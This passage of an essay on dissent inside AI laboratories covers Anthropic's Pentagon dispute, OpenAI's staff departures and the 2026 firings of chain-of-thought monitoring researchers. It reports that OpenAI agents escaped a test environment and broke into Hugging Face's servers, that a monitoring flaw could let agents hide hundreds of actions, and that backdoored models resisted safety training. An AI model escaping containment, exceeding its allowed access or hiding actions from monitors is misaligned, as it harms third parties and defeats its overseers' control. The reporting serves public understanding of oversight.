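| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the government unlawfully punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

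In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and struck them down in August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, he wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. She added that the Pentagon was free to use a different AI supplier.

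The government also changed its account of the danger. It first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, government lawyers argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update. This worry has some technical basis. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model, but tests can miss hidden behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But any supplier could sabotage an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, so its only remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic.

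In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague upheld the other designation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they read "manipulate" in its plain sense, so a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

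According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had considered what appear to be the same two episodes minor. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the Washington ruling because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

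The ruling matters to other laboratories because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and two days later the petition was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the petition because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.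 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". While the petition is pending, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies may still use it.

If Lin is right about the motive, the case resembles what happened to Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald at Thiokol, whose employer put up with their objections until they spoke to outsiders. The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for about two years and praised its work. But Anthropic's public criticism and its final refusal came at almost the same time, so it is hard to know which Hegseth was punishing. Government lawyers said he would have done the same to a company that refused quietly.

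### OpenAI signs

On the evening of 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published some of the terms the next day. They allowed the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

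The published clauses tied these limits to existing rules. The models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy" required human control. Critics objected that this bans only what existing rules already ban, and that the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the limits would still hold if those rules were later loosened.

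OpenAI also relied on practical controls. It would run the models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, keep control of its own safety filters, and keep employees with security clearances involved. On this basis, it claimed to have stronger safeguards than Anthropic's earlier contract. The claim has some merit, because Anthropic had clearer prohibitions but no way to see whether the Pentagon was keeping to them. How well OpenAI's controls work depends on what its cleared employees can see and stop, which outsiders cannot check.

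In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He later apologised for the memo's tone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government should not treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He also admitted that OpenAI's deal had been rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. The word "intentionally" leaves the clause open to dispute, but it still addressed one of Amodei's main worries, and criticism seems to have helped bring it about. Google's staff won no comparable change after their company signed.

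### How staff at other laboratories reacted

Shortly before Hegseth's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get each company to give in by making it fear that the others would, and asked their leaders to refuse together. The letter had more than 300 signatures from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI when it was first reported, and many more people signed later.

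The letter describes a real difficulty. If a laboratory's only reason to refuse is to keep unrestricted AI from the military, its refusal achieves nothing unless every other capable supplier also refuses. Suppose there are three others, each with an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the laboratory values stopping the military at 100 and would lose 20 by refusing, it would agree to the military's terms, because the expected benefit of refusing is only 12.5. If a joint promise raised each rival's chance of refusing to 80%, the expected benefit would be about 51 and the laboratory would refuse.

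OpenAI signed anyway, soon after the letter appeared. Anthropic had refused without any promise from its rivals, and had offered to help with the move to another supplier. So it must have wanted to avoid providing unrestricted AI itself, as well as to keep it from the military.

Some employees continued their objections in court. On 13 March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In California, 38 employees of AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

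The best-known resignation was Caitlin Kalinowski's. She had joined OpenAI from Meta in 2024 and led its robotics and hardware work. She announced her resignation on 7 March and wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She called this first of all a governance concern, since OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits, and said she respected Altman and her team.

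Kalinowski objected largely to the process. Kim and Mauborgne surveyed subsidiary managers and found that they accepted unwelcome decisions more easily when the process was fair. OpenAI made its decision in a hurry and improved the terms only after signing. A slower process might have kept Kalinowski, but she also cared about the substance, and we can't tell from one resignation which mattered more.

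### State direction in China

Chinese laboratories also take instructions from their government, but outsiders know about these mainly from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might give away secrets. Other reports said some employees of DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just drawn worldwide attention, had handed in their passports.

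Officials have also pressed laboratories to use Chinese chips. According to the Financial Times, they encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, even with Huawei's engineers there to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips to run the finished model. DeepSeek complied only in part, but the reported reason was technical, and the reports do not mention any safety objection.

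The Chinese government has also intervened in foreign acquisitions. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Officials began a review in January, reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China, and in April ordered the companies to undo the deal.

These directives concern secrecy, industrial policy and ownership. None is known to have required researchers to do something they thought dangerous, and there is no well-documented case of a Chinese laboratory refusing its government on safety grounds. Many researchers may well support their government's aims, but the lack of known refusals does not show that they do. A researcher who disagreed could not count on the courts or the press for protection, and one whose employer holds their passport cannot easily leave. Historians learned about doubts inside the Soviet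 weapons programme largely because a few people got out, and outsiders may learn about any doubts inside China's laboratories the same way.

### Changing what researchers may call their work

Governments also direct research as partners and funders. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, worked with a consortium of universities, companies and nonprofit groups. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute had sent members a new cooperation agreement. In it, the institute dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The new agreement also left out earlier work on tracing the origin of digital content.

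A new administration is entitled to change its research priorities, and Trump's officials thought their predecessors had used safety as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In June 2025 they renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The reported changes applied to work done with the institute and did not forbid members from studying safety or fairness with their own money.

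The researchers who criticised the agreement to Wired did so anonymously, and it is unclear how many members signed it, left or changed what they were working on. For some research, it would have been easy to comply in name only. A team that tests whether a model can be tricked into giving dangerous advice can call this security research and run the same tests. It is harder to relabel fairness research, such as a study of whether a model treats Black and white loan applicants differently.

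### What let Anthropic refuse

Anthropic did not need the Pentagon's money, since the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company announced in February 2026. But Hegseth threatened much more than the agreement. Anthropic told the California court that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times a year's income from the agreement. Anthropic had an interest in making the damage look large, but its customers were alarmed, and more than a hundred businesses contacted it with questions about the designation.

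The company's other customers therefore protected it only as long as the government could not frighten them away, and it needed a court to prevent that. Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing 27 days after Hegseth's post. The prospect of a lawsuit also affects a company's decision about whether to refuse. If a penalty would cost the company $3 billion but it thinks there is a 70% chance that a judge will cancel the penalty, its expected loss is $900 million. The Washington ruling makes court protection less dependable for the next company that refuses. A Chinese founder whom officials have barred from leaving the country has no comparable protection.

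The government also wanted Anthropic's models, which gave the company more bargaining power than a laboratory with a mediocre model would have had. The government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after announcing the ban, and was soon discussing Mythos.

The influence of Anthropic's own staff is less clear. The company told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its founding purpose. Many of its researchers joined because of that purpose, so signing might have driven away people it could not easily replace. If so, its leaders had an easier choice than Google's, since refusing satisfied both their staff and their own consciences. But this is an inference from who works there. No public poll shows what Anthropic's employees thought, and some may have quietly sided with the Pentagon.

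These advantages did not make refusal inevitable. Google earns far more than Anthropic from other customers and can appeal to the same courts, and hundreds of its employees asked it to refuse. It still signed, and its leaders said that supplying the military was the responsible thing to do. Money and courts make refusal possible, but a laboratory's leaders also have to think the red line is worth defending.

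## How has OpenAI handled internal dissent?

A laboratory's leaders decide whether to defend a red line, so it matters who can replace them. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. Microsoft, OpenAI's main sponsor, had no seat on that board, but the two companies shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful new models before either released them.

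Late in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint panel's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small test had used one and that the panel had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor, just after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

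Microsoft already had the model and could run the test itself, without ordering anyone at OpenAI to act against their safety judgement. A worried employee therefore had no order to refuse and could only tell someone about the test.

### Why did 95% of the staff sign?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later reporting on the board's reasons. Altman had allegedly misled one director into thinking that another wanted a third removed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives.

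Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then wrote to the board that they might follow him unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They added that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. About 95% of roughly 770 employees signed the letter, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left.

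OpenAI's staff put together a joint threat to resign in a weekend, which DeepMind's staff never managed to do over the Pentagon contract. But OpenAI's staff were defending their chief executive, and their sponsor, Microsoft, was offering them jobs. In Albert Hirschman's terms, Microsoft made "exit" (leaving) easy, which made the staff's "voice" (their protest) very powerful.

Some signers were surely loyal to Altman. They had worked with him for years and knew of no reason for his removal. The board had also ignored nearly all of Kim and Mauborgne's criteria for a fair process, since it consulted no staff, allowed no challenge and barely explained itself. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, has said they kept the plan secret because he would have tried to stop them. That may be true, but the secrecy meant that employees heard only one side.

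They also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would have fallen through if the company collapsed. Microsoft said it would match employees' pay, which reduced what they would lose by leaving, but only Altman's return was likely to save the share sale. That December, Business Insider reported that few of the signers wanted to work for Microsoft.

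Peer pressure is the third explanation. Toner said in May 2024 that staff had been made to think the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and that some feared he would retaliate if they did not support him. She is not a neutral witness, but such pressure could have grown as more people signed. When half the staff had signed, the roughly 385 who had not would not have stood out, but at 95% only about 38 were left, few enough for a manager to list from memory. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what people thought than the first few hundred.

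These motives can coexist in one person, and nobody polled the staff anonymously, so we can't tell from the letter how many employees trusted Altman. Transformer found that Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe and Jan Leike, all known for their concern about safety, apparently did not sign. All four had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024. But Transformer was writing about people who had left, so this doesn't show what happened to the other employees who didn't sign. Declining to sign also didn't mean supporting the board, since Leike separately called on it to resign.

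In March 2024 an outside law firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. Altman said he should have handled his dispute with a former director with more grace. Transformer, citing The Washington Post, reports that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. The inquiry may therefore have missed employees who were afraid to speak.

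### The computing power promised to Leike's team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute".

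OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Transformer describes the promise more broadly, as 20% of the company's total computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 500 a few years later, it would still owe the team only 20 units, or 4% of the later total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed insiders, that the team never came close to receiving its share and that management repeatedly turned down its requests.

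Altman replied that he agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it. He did not say how much computing power the team had received. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week.

Management never told Leike's researchers to stop working on safety, an order they could have refused. But experiments on large models need large computers, so it could limit their work through their computing budget. Management may have had good reason to turn down some of their requests, because every team at OpenAI wanted more computing power than it got. But OpenAI had publicly promised computing power to Leike's team, and his statement reads like a case of psychological contract breach.

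### Exit agreements that put equity at risk

OpenAI also made it harder for former employees to explain why they had left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or disclose that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told The New York Times that about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, was at stake. He had quit because he no longer believed OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, and wanted to be free to say so.

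Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He could have signed them without noticing the provision. Even if OpenAI never used it, the threat could still have worked, because the company would have no need to carry it out if people kept quiet.

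Within days of the public criticism, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. The criticism may have worked so quickly because the policy was hard to defend and OpenAI lost little by dropping it.

In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's earlier non-disclosure agreements, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

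### Why did OpenAI dismiss Leopold Aschenbrenner?

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that an internal investigation had accused both of leaking, and that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and methods from foreign spies, especially Chinese ones, and he shared it with the board after a serious security incident. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #8* that the human resources department then gave Aschenbrenner an official warning and told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before OpenAI dismissed him, investigators asked about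 his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman.

OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner over a leak. Aschenbrenner says he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety after checking it for sensitive material, and that colleagues often asked outsiders for such comments. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with a security incident and told the board about it before he joined.

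Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared a document, but disagree about whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for doing the same. If other staff regularly sent out such documents without punishment, OpenAI probably had another reason for dismissing him, but Aschenbrenner is the main source for the claim that they did.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

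In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports their argument that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
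- let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not punish people who disclose risks publicly after other channels have failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its board's new Safety and Security Committee. Altman sat on that committee until September 2024, so an employee with a complaint about him had reason to hesitate before taking it there.

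Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signers called the company reckless but gave few details. The signers had said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. That is a fair answer, but readers still couldn't tell whether the signers knew of a specific danger they couldn't disclose or were worried in general. Kokotajlo's account of the India test was one of the few specific claims that outsiders could check, and Microsoft eventually confirmed the core of it.

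### Moving safety staff into other teams

Superalignment was the first of several specialist groups that OpenAI closed.

| Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024, as its leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for general AI | Dissolved in October 2024, when its head left |
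| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting OpenAI's mission | Dissolved in February 2026, when its head became chief futurist |

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of AGI Readiness, left the company. Brundage wrote that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that the world wasn't ready either. He also wanted more freedom to publish.

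OpenAI restructured again in August 2026. CTech traces the affected group back to the AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, and lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of systems safety, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, among recent departures.

When OpenAI closed Superalignment, it said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. There is a good case for this, since researchers who work beside developers see a model early enough to change its training, while a separate team may get a finished product and a deadline. A separate team is also easy to ignore, as Leike's experience suggests.

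However, the change may make dissent harder. If a company moves 12 safety researchers from one team into 12 product teams, every product gains someone who knows the hazards, but each researcher may now be the only person on the team who objects. In Milgram's experiments, few people continued to the highest shock after two peers had refused. Managers who judge a product team by its launch date may also be less willing to listen to a colleague who delays it. The effect on product safety depends on whether the specialists can still stop a launch, which a company's organisation chart does not show.

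### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, opposed the company's plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed her. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports the company's explanation, that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and her response that this was "absolutely false". OpenAI also said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

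The timing alone can't show that OpenAI punished her for her objection. A senior policy executive is probably opposing some product at any given time, so almost any dismissal would follow a dispute. OpenAI's decision to act on the discrimination accusation doesn't show that the accusation was true either. Outsiders would need to see the complaint and OpenAI's investigation to judge either claim, and neither is public.

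That same week, an OpenAI researcher resigned over plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She explained in The New York Times that she feared the ads could be used to manipulate people.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang's work at OpenAI

The most disputed dismissals came in October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on keeping AI models' reasoning visible. Before joining OpenAI, they led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning, because it gives people a rare view of how an AI agent makes decisions. Jasmine Wang co-wrote it, as did senior people at OpenAI and its rivals. Wang also helped lead a campaign for governments to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

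The fullest account of the following months is a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

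By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a director and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, argued internally that METR needed more access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days.

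METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' records. This made him both an authorised investigator and an outside campaigner on a subject OpenAI regarded as secret. Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

### The leak inquiry and the phone checks

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more capable but its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the report confused, but also warned of a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak.

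Security staff interviewed several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the three's Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

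Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three deny being its source and say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

Disappearing messages make these denials hard to test, because once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether anyone leaked the company's secrets. Korbak says that people across Silicon Valley use the setting as a basic security measure, though an investigator might suspect someone who uses it of hiding a leak.

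### The reasons OpenAI gave

| Person | What they say OpenAI told them | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way and used unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, so OpenAI no longer trusted him | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

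All three say they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ, Wang had once needed access to the executive's inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, OpenAI must object to something else Wang did, but it has not said what. The spokeswoman also said that Signal was not approved for company business but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

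Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true. The company could have authorised him to talk to METR, and to Greenblatt as its contractor, but forbidden him to do so on a private app. If so, it matters whether OpenAI had made that rule clear and whether it had punished anyone else for breaking it.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with such experts. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and top executives.

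The fired safety researchers wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni said in a post that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October, in a statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They made these points:

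- A thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information.
- It had also found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described.
- OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and debates about safety took place there every day.
- It was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.
- It agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

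They declined to give details, saying they generally kept employment matters private. OpenAI separately told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

### What is agreed, disputed and undisclosed

Both sides agree that the three worked on safety, that Korbak had an approved role in the METR inquiry, that OpenAI examined their use of Signal, and that Wang had access to an executive's email. They dispute whether any of the three mishandled sensitive information and whether their advocacy influenced the decision. OpenAI has not disclosed what the information was, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but that would not show who shared it.

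Some evidence favours OpenAI. It had tolerated a good deal of public criticism from these employees. In earlier posts collected by Mowshowitz, Balesni wrote, as an OpenAI employee, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. Anthropic also guards its designs. When it gave METR staff access similar to its employees' in October, it told employees not to share model architectures with them.

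People who suspect retaliation point out that OpenAI removed three leading advocates of monitoring at once. An honest leak inquiry could have had the same result, because the suspected leaker was an outside safety researcher and most of his contacts at OpenAI were probably safety researchers too. If 90% of them were, and OpenAI dismissed three of them at random, all three would be safety researchers about 73% of the time (0.9³). Better evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other people it interviewed, and whether any of them had also used Signal.

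The safety concern and the trade secret were also closely related. Balesni wanted companies to rule out designs that hide a model's reasoning, and OpenAI considered the design of its models one of its most valuable secrets. Someone who discusses the danger with outsiders has to avoid revealing whether their employer is building such a model. An employee and a security officer could disagree in good faith about whether the employee had removed everything confidential.

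Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons it cannot make public, but former employees he quotes think it has used vague accusations before. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for. Privacy is a reasonable argument for not telling the public what the three did, but it does not explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from them, if it did. The public record does not establish either retaliation or serious misconduct.

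OpenAI's motive makes less difference to the employees who remain. If they don't know which conversation led to the dismissals, the safe course is to avoid outside researchers altogether, even when the company allows contact. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside researchers. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three.

None of these accounts mentions a request from Microsoft or any other investor. OpenAI depends on investors, so it has a reason to protect designs that could win the commercial race, but that does not show that a sponsor wanted these people gone.

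### What happened after October

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of Congress asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed others for raising concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the members gave OpenAI until 13 November to respond.

The members of Congress also cited a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar.

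Outside researchers later found weaknesses in the monitoring too. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, and they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not checked the repairs. The findings suggest the employees' concern was reasonable, but they don't prove that following the employees' advice would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

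On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, blaming the attack on an internal culture that put growth and speed before safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had investigated openly, strengthened its safeguards and been singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations. If the case continues, it could reveal internal warnings and how managers responded to them, much as the Challenger inquiry did at Thiokol.

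On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The three fired researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off, but METR was one of the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's September promise to give assessors the same access as employees. In October, Wang had worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the assessors what was really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

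## Why does private dissent sometimes become open, and does it change decisions?

An employee who is afraid to speak alone may speak once enough colleagues have done so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model of crowds on this idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if no one else is rioting. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. Once the first person breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Two people are now rioting, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

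Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so no one joins in. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob and the second as respectable citizens watching a vandal.

In general, let *F*(*n*) be the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower. If *n* people are acting now, *F*(*n*) will act next, and the crowd stops growing when *F*(*n*) = *n*. *F*(1) is 2 in the first crowd, so the riot spreads, but only 1 in the second, so it stops. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25, and the final number of rioters jumped from about 6 to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. An outsider could not see such a small difference in spread, so the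 silence of a laboratory's staff is a poor guide to how close they are to protesting.

The economist Timur Kuran explained why open dissent often surprises even the people who take part in it. Under social pressure, people misstate their real views in public, which he called preference falsification. Everyone who does this makes the official view look more popular than it is, which gives others a reason to hide their doubts too. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken four months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. People usually exaggerate their foresight afterwards, so the true surprise may have been greater.

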